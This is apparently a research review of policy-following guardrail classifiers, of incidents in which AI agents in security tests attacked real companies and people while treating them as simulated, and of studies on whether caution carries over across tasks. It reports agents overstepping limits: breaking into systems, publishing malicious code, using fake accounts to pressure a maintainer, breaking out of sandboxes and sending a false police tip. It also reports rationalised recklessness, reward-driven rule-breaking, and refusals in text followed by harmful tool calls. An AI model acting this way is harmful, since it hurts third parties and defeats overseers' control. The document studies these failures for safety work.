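Specialised safety training made models worse at adapting to a new policy. On the random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 14 with its own category list and 24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model it came from, scored 44 with Bluesky's policy. Shieldstral, a guardrail model trained to accept different policies, flagged 34 percent of the random posts and scored 13, while its general-purpose counterpart scored 35. A guardrail model that accepts a written policy may therefore follow it less well than an ordinary model does.

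Platforms can also put past moderation decisions in the prompt instead of rules. Majumdar and colleagues found that this worked about as well as rules for Gemini, with an F1 of 59. After a rule change, the platform would have to replace the decisions that no longer apply. The researchers didn't test a change of policy over time and describe its effect as an open question.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that checks content against a written policy supplied by the developer. Developers can download it in two sizes and run it themselves. The model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict, and developers can read that reasoning and revise the policy accordingly. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still perform better on complex risks, and that reasoning about every item takes time and computing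 power.

### Speed and price

A platform may have to check an image before anyone can see it, so speed matters. In Song and colleagues' tests, PolicyShiftGuard-7B took 0.16 seconds per case, compared with 1.0 for GPT-5.4 and 6.0 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Its short answers help make it fast without reducing its accuracy, since versions trained to write out their reasoning first did worse.

Reasoning made SingGuard slightly more accurate. On the cases with changing rules, its slow mode was 74.15 percent accurate and took 7.28 seconds per item, while its fast mode was 71.95 percent accurate and took 0.43 seconds. A hybrid mode, which reasons further only if the model isn't confident in its first answer, was 73.83 percent accurate and took 0.67 seconds. The model's confidence can change when a definition changes, because the rules are part of the input. But a model that misses a new ban may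 be confident in the old answer and stop too early.

Longer policies also slow classification. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with pictures per minute when given the full Bluesky policy, and 61 when given only the category descriptions. Gemini cost up to $49 for the 4,000 posts, or about 1.2 cents each. At that price, checking all 1.14 billion posts that the researchers collected between March and December 2025 would cost about $14 million. Posts without pictures would probably cost less, and a platform could use a cheap classifier to select posts for closer review.

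### Ambiguous wording

A supplied policy settles the definition only where its wording is clear. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 received the same Bluesky policy and usually agreed. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of it. Gemma labelled one crude insult aimed at Christians as intolerance because of its target, while Qwen labelled it as rude because of its language. Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, so many of these cases may have no clear right answer.

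The models also relied on a small part of the text. When Majumdar and colleagues asked for supporting excerpts, about 40 percent of the policy's 177 rules were never cited by either model. Some of those rules may not have applied to the posts. Still, a platform that edits one clause among thousands of words can't assume that the model will apply the change. It could check by classifying posts that the edit should affect, once under each version of the policy. Bai and colleagues warn that ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting rules can also make SingGuard's judgements inconsistent.

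### Control over the rules

Changing what a fixed classifier counts as harm takes new labels, retraining and several people's work. If the classifier instead reads its policy from a prompt, one person with access to that prompt can change the definition of harm for every user within minutes. This is useful when a new harm appears, but a careless or malicious edit takes effect just as fast.

A model that follows policies well will also follow bad ones. PolicyShiftBench rewards models for blocking political slogans when the policy requires political neutrality, and SafeEditBench rewards them for blocking a kiss under L5. The same ability would let a government or company suppress criticism by writing a policy paragraph that describes it. A model with a fixed list is somewhat harder to misuse this way, but only because it is hard to change.

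In Xu and colleagues' training process, GPT-4o examines the images that SafeVision misclassified. If they show content that the policy doesn't define, GPT-4o updates the policy for the next round of training. This can fill gaps in the policy, but it also means that a model determines part of what the classifier treats as harmful.

One advantage of written policies is that outsiders can read them. A conventional classifier's definition is spread over its training labels, which companies rarely publish. A platform could publish its policy text with a record of every edit, and protect a few prohibitions from ordinary edits. Nearly all of PolicyShiftBench's nudity policies, for instance, prohibit sexualised images of children without exception, whatever else they allow.

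## What do agents trained in simulations do when the consequences are real?

Agents trained in simulations sometimes treat real situations as simulated. In 2026 tests, several AI models attacked real companies and people while writing that their targets were part of an exercise. Others recognised a target as real but assumed they had permission to attack it. A guardrail model can read a written policy, but in four of the best-documented cases the agents' instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits.

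### Why agents practise on fake systems

An agent learns partly by attempting tasks many times and receiving a reward when it succeeds. If it trained on the live internet, its failed attempts would leave false orders and deleted records. So developers build mock shops, inboxes and company networks, which they can reset after every attempt.

Cybersecurity exercises ask agents to do things that would be harmful elsewhere. In the usual format, capture the flag, the agent reads a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. Using the same commands to break into a stranger's machine is a crime in most countries.

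An attack on a computer system is an offence only if the system is real and nobody with authority over it agreed to the attack. Security firms routinely break into real systems with their clients' consent. An agent may be unable to tell whether either condition holds, because designers put realistic details into practice networks.

### Four exercises with a live connection

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by one outside partner, identified as Irregular in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Axios clarified in a correction that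 the models did not "escape". Anthropic had also left off the cybersecurity safeguards its products include, as is standard in capability tests.

| Model | How it came to a real target | What it did there | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Made its practice target unreachable by accident | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | Used up its computing allowance |
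| Opus 4.7 | Found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and deleted a user account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Found a way online early in the exercise | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security firm's live database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its practice target, which shut down after 24 hours | Broke into a company's system and downloaded files | Recognised a real company and stopped |

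Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, which brings the total to seven. Fifteen outside machines installed the package that Mythos 5 published. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, so ordinary users were probably not harmed.

The early version of Opus 4.6 recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort it, but a second configuration error stopped the abort command from working. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and in between it broke into the outsider's machine.

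### The July explanation

Anthropic knew about three of the incidents by July, after reviewing about 141,000 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them mainly to a false belief. The instructions had ruled out internet access, so the models assumed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the test.

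Early in its run, Mythos 5 correctly wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* still described the September report as a case of a test environment misleading the model by accident.

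By then, Anthropic had changed its mind and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. The September report attributes the models' actions to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

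Researchers can test these explanations against each other by giving the agent good evidence that the target is real. If the agent has only misjudged the setting, it should stop. If it is indifferent to the setting, it should change what it writes but continue to act the same way.

### Changing the evidence

Anthropic's researchers went back to points in the transcripts just before a harmful step, edited what the model had seen, and reran the model from there. They call this resampling. When a replay lasted several steps, another Claude model simulated the outside world.

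| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | No significant change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Dropped its original route in every replay |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Engaged the real target in 67% of replays, against 69% without the edit |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
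| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model | The real company's name replaced with a fictional one | Backed off in 0%, against 5.5% without the edit |
| Research model | Its reasoning made to begin with a statement that the target was real | Backed off in 100% |

Mythos 5's behavior seems the least affected by evidence that the consequences are real. At the point where it committed to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11 percent of replays without signs of a real internet and about 88 percent with them. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays with those signs, much the same as without them.

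But the signs had less effect on its answers about harm. When the researchers asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in 17 percent of replays with the added signs and 10 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The signs may have changed its estimate of whether the servers were real, but not of whether anyone could get hurt. The agent did drop its plan when told plainly that the host was public, which a completely indifferent agent would not have done. Even then, in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

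The researchers found stronger evidence of bias. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results likely to be real. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real after only 1 percent of its actions. It described the evidence as simulated after 72 percent and did not address the question after the rest. The model could therefore recognise real evidence, but it hardly ever did so during the task.

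The model's answers to follow-up questions also changed during the run. Shortly after it committed to its plan, about 88 percent of them acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was nearly zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. By then the model had gathered more evidence that the internet was real, so the share should have risen.

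However, follow-up questions are an unreliable measure. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers to an ordinary question and in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56 percent of these cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent.

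Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In 89 percent of answers it said that the company was real, but in 75 percent it also said that it was authorised to access the company's system. When the researchers asked who had given that authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none. In replays, its written reasoning mentioned ownership or permission only 1.5 percent of the time. The model had the right rule available but failed to check whether it applied. As the table shows, its behaviour changed in response to information about permission, but not to information about whether the company was real.

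The research model did run a long series of tests to find out whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. A fresh copy of the model judged that 66 percent of the evidence from those tests pointed to a real system, compared with 31 percent for the original model during the run. In July, Anthropic had cautiously welcomed this model's decision to stop as a possible sign that newer models behave better. That decision now looks lucky, since the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays.

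In one replay, the researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. It quit every time within four turns of losing its target. It had no such option in the original exercise, so part of its persistence there came from the test's design.

### Testing newer models in a replica

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It ran each model 150 times and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. The share was 82 percent for Mythos 5, 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1.

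The main caveat is that the replica was itself a simulation. In every run with a severely harmful act, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of these runs. In the other 24 percent, it accepted the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people or companies as bots or actors. These conclusions were broadly correct because no real people were involved, so the replica can't show how often a model would treat a real victim as fake.

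Rates of 31 or 82 percent also don't apply to ordinary use. Another AI system ran each scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permissions. The comparison between models is more informative, though it too depends on how the AI system running the scenarios behaved.

The difference between models also appeared outside cybersecurity. Anthropic set up jobs in software and data engineering that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the enclosure meant to confine it. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

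### Learning that nothing is real

Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that this may bias its models, when they are uncertain, towards concluding that they are in a simulation.

Bayes' rule shows how strong such a bias could be. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 training situation in 1,000 was real. The agent later sees evidence that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the situation is real are then

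(1 / 999) × 100 ≈ 0.1,

which is a probability of about 9 percent. If half the training situations had been real, the same evidence would give 99 percent. An agent could thus reason correctly from its training and still be badly wrong in deployment.

A wrong estimate isn't enough to justify an attack, though. Let p be the probability that the target is real. Suppose that attacking a real victim does 100 times as much harm as solving a simulated exercise does good. Going ahead makes sense only if

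1 − p > 100p,

so p has to be below about 1 percent. At one point in its replayed transcript, Mythos 5 put the chance of a real target at 5 percent. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 percent, or less, and defended the step it was taking. By the invented numbers, even 2 percent would have been a reason to stop.

Simulated training could also contribute to this second error. If an agent's harmful actions never hurt anyone real in training, the agent may not learn to be careful when there is a small chance that they will.

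Anthropic searched its training records and found that in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Examples included guessing large numbers of passwords and paying with a colleague's card. The model was right that the websites and applications were simulated. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer-use tasks, and in some of them a fault had made the intended solution unavailable.

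That shows the excuse existed in training, but not that training strengthened it. Mythos 5 made the excuse less often as its training went on. Late in training, Opus 5 made it in 0.21 percent of episodes on the affected kinds of task, compared with 0.14 percent for Mythos 5, yet Opus 5 behaved much better in the replica. Other kinds of biased reasoning were also far more common. Of the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, 42 percent involved reasoning that the tests wouldn't check a violation, and only 0.5 percent involved the claim that nothing was real.

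A belief in simulation also can't explain all four incidents. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but treated the outsider's machines as part of the exercise. Both were wrong about which targets were in scope. An agent trained only on targets it is allowed to attack could learn to assume it has permission, just as it learns to assume it is in a simulation, although Anthropic didn't test this.

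The company found no single root cause, but it thinks it made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out some early training tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. It left them out partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now calls that decision a mistake.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that during its own testing between 25 and 28 July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

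The UK AISI exercise, unlike Irregular's, had internet access on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's incident report, quoted by Willison (2026), counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts by several models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

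The July explanation of the earlier incidents doesn't apply here, because nobody had told Mythos 5 that there was no internet access. The model did write that the maintainer was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines how it reached that conclusion and whether it mattered.

During a long task, software periodically condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary, which the agent then works from. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They first replaced misleading words in it, such as "persona" for a real person. Then they added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real, unrelated human and that the internet was live. They replayed the episode from this summary, sometimes letting the model continue its task and sometimes asking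 it about the situation. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions.

Once given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued attacking in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25.

The model thus knew the rule but did not apply it, a gap that a matched pair of test cases is meant to reveal. But one copy of the model answered the question and another carried out the task, so the second may never have considered the matter. Across the models tested, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking replays contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In one such passage, about GitHub, a website where developers share code, Mythos 5 wrote that "it's public GitHub, careful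 — but this is presumably staged".

These replays seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement about the public internet stopped Mythos 5. The position of the information may explain the difference. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's scope stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. AISI's clarifications were in a long summary of work that was already heading towards an attack.

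Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid justification that Mythos 5 gave, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. An agent that was merely confused would presumably also give some invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. The researchers suspect that training favours conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training process.

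They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. The share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party was

- 60 percent for Mythos 5
- 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra
- 8 percent for Opus 4.8
- 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol
- 1 percent for Opus 5
- 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1
- zero for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5.

The newer Claude models may have learned better judgement, or they may have become better at noticing that someone is testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 percent of runs, while the later Claude models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real target.

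Models also sometimes judge that they are in a simulation when the work is real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model said the test was a simulation.

### How much was the tests' fault?

Better tests would have prevented most of the damage. A sealed network would have kept all four of Irregular's exercises away from real companies, and Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the instructions had made clear which systems were in scope. AISI also accepts part of the blame. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted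 real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also said the test conditions don't reflect how Mythos 5 is used commercially.

Poor design explains how the models reached real targets, but not why Mythos 5 continued in three replays where it was told not to attack, or why different models behaved so differently in the same replica.

Anthropic's next report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), covered tasks unrelated to hacking. It describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, or worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

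In the best-known case, a model sent police a false murder tip. On 18 July, Anthropic had the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and included a police form for submitting information. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene and submitted the form, but the page did not describe a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

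The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. On a mock website, submitting a completed form would have counted as a success and harmed no one. The list left out a harm that the people who wrote it would surely have recognised, much as chatbot safety tests once left out emotional reliance. It is unclear whether the model thought the page was a mock-up, so this case supports the test-design explanation better than any claim about what the model believed.

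Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company told the police on 7 October, and they then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring works.

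Clearer instructions are only a partial remedy. According to a Korean summary of the October report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks that specifying the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have avoided some of the failures. But the summary adds that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use.

### A deletion in ordinary work

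The PocketOS deletion, in which a coding agent wiped a company's live data, shows the harm such ambiguity can do outside a test. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. If that explanation is true, it is consistent with a mistaken belief about the setting, but it also means the agent ran an irreversible command on a guess. Opus 4.7 did something similar when it assumed that a real company had agreed to take part in its exercise. In both cases somebody had access to the missing fact, and the agent neither looked for it nor asked.

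Poor design also contributed, because the access token was too powerful and the deletion took effect immediately. The cloud provider's new recovery period makes such a mistake reversible, but another agent that finds such a token could still guess wrong.

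## Does caution learned on some tasks carry over to others?

Caution carries over only partly. In the experiments that measured both, agents' skill carried over to new tasks more completely than their caution did. Developers can't train an agent on every task it will be given. For example, a coding agent that has learned not to delete one company's live data will later work with other databases and commands.

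### Copying a careful teacher

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to copy a teacher on some tasks, then measured how closely they matched it on new ones. An unsafe teacher tried only to finish the task, while a safe teacher also dealt with risks. If caution transferred as easily as skill, agents would match either kind of teacher about equally well on new tasks.

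In one experiment, a small neural network flew a simulated quadcopter to a target position. It practised on 30 targets and then had to reach 10 new ones. One safe teacher steered around 25 fixed, forbidden cubes. Another had learned to cope with a pushing force of up to a fifth of the quadcopter's weight.

In another experiment, Llama 3.2, a language model with 1 billion parameters, filled in customer records through a simulated web browser. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules in the teacher's prompt. The rules included warning the user before saving personal details and flagging phone numbers that didn't have ten digits. The student trained on 24 types of task and was then tested on six new ones.

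| Experiment | Teacher | Error on practised tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Copes with a pushing force | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Customer records | Follows the seven rules | 16.5% | 25.9% |

The quadcopter errors are squared distances from the teacher's actions, scaled so that a student that always output zero would score 10,000. The customer-records errors are the share of actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's.

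Students did about equally well on practised tasks whichever teacher they had copied. With quadcopters, the safe teachers' students had errors on new targets about six to eight times as large as those of the unsafe teacher's student. With customer records, the safe teacher's student did worse on new tasks than on practised ones, while the unsafe teacher's student did almost as well.

These errors measure differences from the teacher, not harm. A quadcopter can stray from its teacher's path without entering a forbidden cube, and a student that warns the user counts as wrong if its wording differs from the teacher's. The customer-records student also wasn't given the seven rules, so it had to learn them from examples of the teacher following them.

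### Why safe behaviour is harder to copy

Slutzky and colleagues' explanation is that a small change in the task can require a large change in safe behaviour. For example, a robot might face a pillar with two delivery points close together behind it. If the robot ignores the pillar, it sets off in almost the same direction for both points, but if it has to avoid the pillar, it may need to go left for one and right for the other.

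The Lipschitz constant measures how steep such a relationship can get. Let K(q) be the best controller for task q. Then the Lipschitz constant L is the largest value of

|K(q₁) − K(q₂)| / |q₁ − q₂|

over all pairs of tasks. If L = 2, a new task that is 0.1 away from a practised one needs a controller at most 0.2 away from one the agent already knows. If L = 20, the right controller could be 2 away, so the practised task is a much poorer guide.

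Slutzky and colleagues prove that adding a safety requirement can make L much larger. In the simplest version of their setting, the state of the system is a single number:

next state = a · state + b · action + disturbance.

The controller tries to keep the total of q · state² + r · action² low. Changing q, the weight on deviations from zero, changes the task. The ordinary controller does best on average against random disturbances, and the safe one does best against the worst disturbance of a limited size. If a is small enough, then

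L_safe / L_unsafe ≥ 1 / (a · (2 + 4b²/r)).

With a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and r = 1, the map from tasks to safe controllers is at least 4.2 times as steep as the map to ordinary controllers. As a gets smaller, disturbances die out faster on their own and the ordinary controller has less need to change with the task, so the ratio can grow without limit. But with a = 0.25 and b = 0.9, the lower bound is only 0.76, which doesn't guarantee that the safe map is steeper. In simulations, the safe map was consistently steeper, including in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

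The theorem compares the correct controllers themselves, so more practice on the same tasks would not remove the difficulty, even if it made the agent perfectly safe on all of them. In a simulation of this setting with a state of ten numbers, the error on new tasks was 1,266 with the safety requirement and 14 without it.

The proof covers coping with disturbances but not avoiding forbidden places, and it uses steepness as a stand-in for how hard the behaviour is to learn. The experiments all used imitation. An agent that learns by trial and error, with feedback on its own violations, might learn caution that transfers better.

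### When breaking the rule pays

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained agents with that kind of feedback. The tasks contain what Shen calls a reward–context conflict, in which the agent can finish the job within the rules but the highest reward requires breaking them. In one set of tasks, the agent can run computing jobs locally or send them to an outside service. Its instructions limit the number of requests it may send, but nothing stops it from sending more. Extra requests get more real work done, so they earn more reward.

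Shen also gave the agent the same jobs with a larger allowance. The same series of requests then does the same work and earns the same reward, but no longer breaks a rule. The two versions are a matched pair that differs only in the definition of harm.

When Shen trained a model with 4 billion parameters on task reward alone, it learned to exceed the allowance, even though only a quarter of its training tasks contained a conflict. After 128 training updates, 97.9 percent of its attempts at the restricted jobs were profitable violations, in which the agent exceeded the allowance and earned more than it could have by staying within it. A check of work quality alone would have shown an improvement.

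To discourage this, Shen subtracted 1 point from the reward of any run in which the agent broke a rule, even if it later put things right. In principle, such a penalty works if it exceeds the extra reward from breaking the rule. In one billing task, the best rule-abiding run earned 0.87 and a violating run earned 0.91, which the penalty reduces to −0.09.

The table compares the original model with versions trained with and without the penalty, on 24 jobs that each appeared with a small and a large allowance:

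| Result | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small allowance: broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Small allowance: finished without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Large allowance: lawfully used the extra requests | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Large allowance: work done, where 1 is all of it | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The agent trained with the penalty hadn't simply learned to send few requests whatever the allowance. In one pair, it sent 9 requests under the small allowance and 17 under the large one, and finished all the work under the large one.

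It also overstepped less often than the other two models under a kind of permission it hadn't seen in training. Shen gave each account its own limit, so an agent was no longer allowed to use one account's spare allowance for another. The agent trained with the penalty broke these limits in 15 of 96 attempts, compared with 33 for the original model and 78 for the model trained on task reward alone.

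A harder test used tasks in which the agent had to prepare a file and publish it with a valid test report and approval. Partway through, the owner changed the rule for what counted as valid, so a report that had met the old rule no longer qualified. None of the agents had trained on such tasks. On 32 of them, the agent trained on task reward alone finished without a violation in 53.1 percent of attempts, compared with 89.1 percent for the agent trained with the penalty.

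The original model scored 67.2 percent, so about 14 of the 36 percentage points between the two trained agents come from training on task reward, which made the model worse, and about 22 come from the penalty, which made it better.

The comparison with the original model matters even more in another of Shen's tests. Two agents were trained only to repair software and certify the repairs, and then had to divide up resources within a spending limit. The agent trained on task reward committed profitable violations in 45.2 percent of attempts, compared with 27.4 percent for the agent trained with the penalty and 32.3 percent for the original model. Counting unprofitable violations too, the original model and the agent trained with the penalty each broke the rules in 39 of 62 attempts. Across these two very different kinds of rule, the penalty mostly kept the agent from getting worse than the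 original model.

### The same harms with new tools

Caution transfers well between tools when the harms are already familiar to the model. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, added a small trained component to three language models. Before each action, the component condenses the conversation so far into eight vectors and feeds them to the model. It is meant to make the agent stop when a series of innocent-looking requests adds up to something harmful.

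The researchers trained the component on 55 tasks involving a file system. They then tested it on 295 harmful tasks in eight other settings, including a database, an online shop and a code-hosting site. The figures are the share of harmful tasks that the agent completed:

| Model | New tools, no defence | New tools, with component | File system, with component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
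| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 6.8% | 12.9% |

The protection was about as strong with the new tools as with the file system, even though the file-system tasks included the ones used in training. The component caused no unnecessary refusals in 50 ordinary tasks. Another defence trained on the same 55 tasks wrongly refused something in three of ten database tasks and two of ten terminal tasks.

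How Dai and colleagues made their training examples probably explains much of this. They showed each model the whole harmful request at once, collected its answers and kept only the safe ones as targets. The component then learned to produce the same refusals when the request arrived in pieces. Training therefore extended a judgement the model could already make to split requests, and that judgement doesn't depend much on which tool the agent is using.

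The definition of harm was the same for every tool. If people decided that a new kind of act was harmful, but the model didn't refuse even a plain request for it, this method would have no refusals to learn from.

### Refusing in words and refusing in actions

An agent that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out when it has tools. In *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), all six models sometimes refused a harmful request in text while making the forbidden tool call. Even with system prompts that stressed safety, this happened 219 times.

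In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) counted how often a refusal in chat failed to carry over to tool use. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave them to five models with and without tools. Simple programs checked each tool call for forbidden features, such as a missing approval or a request for protected data.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Same, with a safety reminder |
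|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to make an unsafe tool call afterwards. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

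The requests with tools also named the tools to use, so part of the difference could come from the wording. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept each request the same and changed the surrounding instructions one step at a time. Telling eight models that they were agents had little effect on refusals. Showing them the relevant tools reduced refusals in all eight, even when the instructions asked for a reply in words. Explicitly telling them to call a tool reduced refusals further.

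Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when models were explicitly told to act than in ordinary chat. The largest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 94.1 percent of harmful requests in chat and 9.6 percent when told to act.

The models still detected harm. Rodríguez and colleagues could tell from the models' internal activations whether a request was harmful, but when tools were present, that signal had to be much stronger before the models refused. A new definition of harm wouldn't fix this. Mythos 5 had a similar problem when it described an attack as out of scope and then continued it.

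Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether training models to refuse in text would close the gap, using small open-weight models that could fetch web pages. In three combinations of model and training method, the models made fewer calls for harmful requests and still used the tool for ordinary ones, though some harmful calls remained. In other combinations, the training damaged ordinary tool use. A drop in harmful calls therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned caution, because the model may have stopped calling its tools altogether.

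Counting calls can also mislead because a model can give a harmful answer without making one. Before any such training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8 percent of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer without fetching anything for another 59.5 percent. The tool in these tests could only read pages, so the harm was in the answer, whereas a call that deletes files or sends money can itself do damage.

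### Habits that outlast their setting

Permissive habits can also carry over. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools after finishing a task. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. Preparing for a medical appointment might require combining an insurance record with emails and a calendar entry, but if an employer later asks about the user, the agent should disclose much less.

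The researchers built 48 sequences of ordinary tasks followed by safety tests, then compared each self-updating agent with a copy that couldn't update itself. The self-updating agents usually completed more of the later tasks. But they broke safety rules that the copies followed, for example by acting on earlier permissions in a setting where they no longer applied.

The researchers searched for tasks that would produce such failures and chose safety tests that the copies passed. Their results therefore show that a useful habit can become harmful in a new setting, but not how often this happens in normal use.

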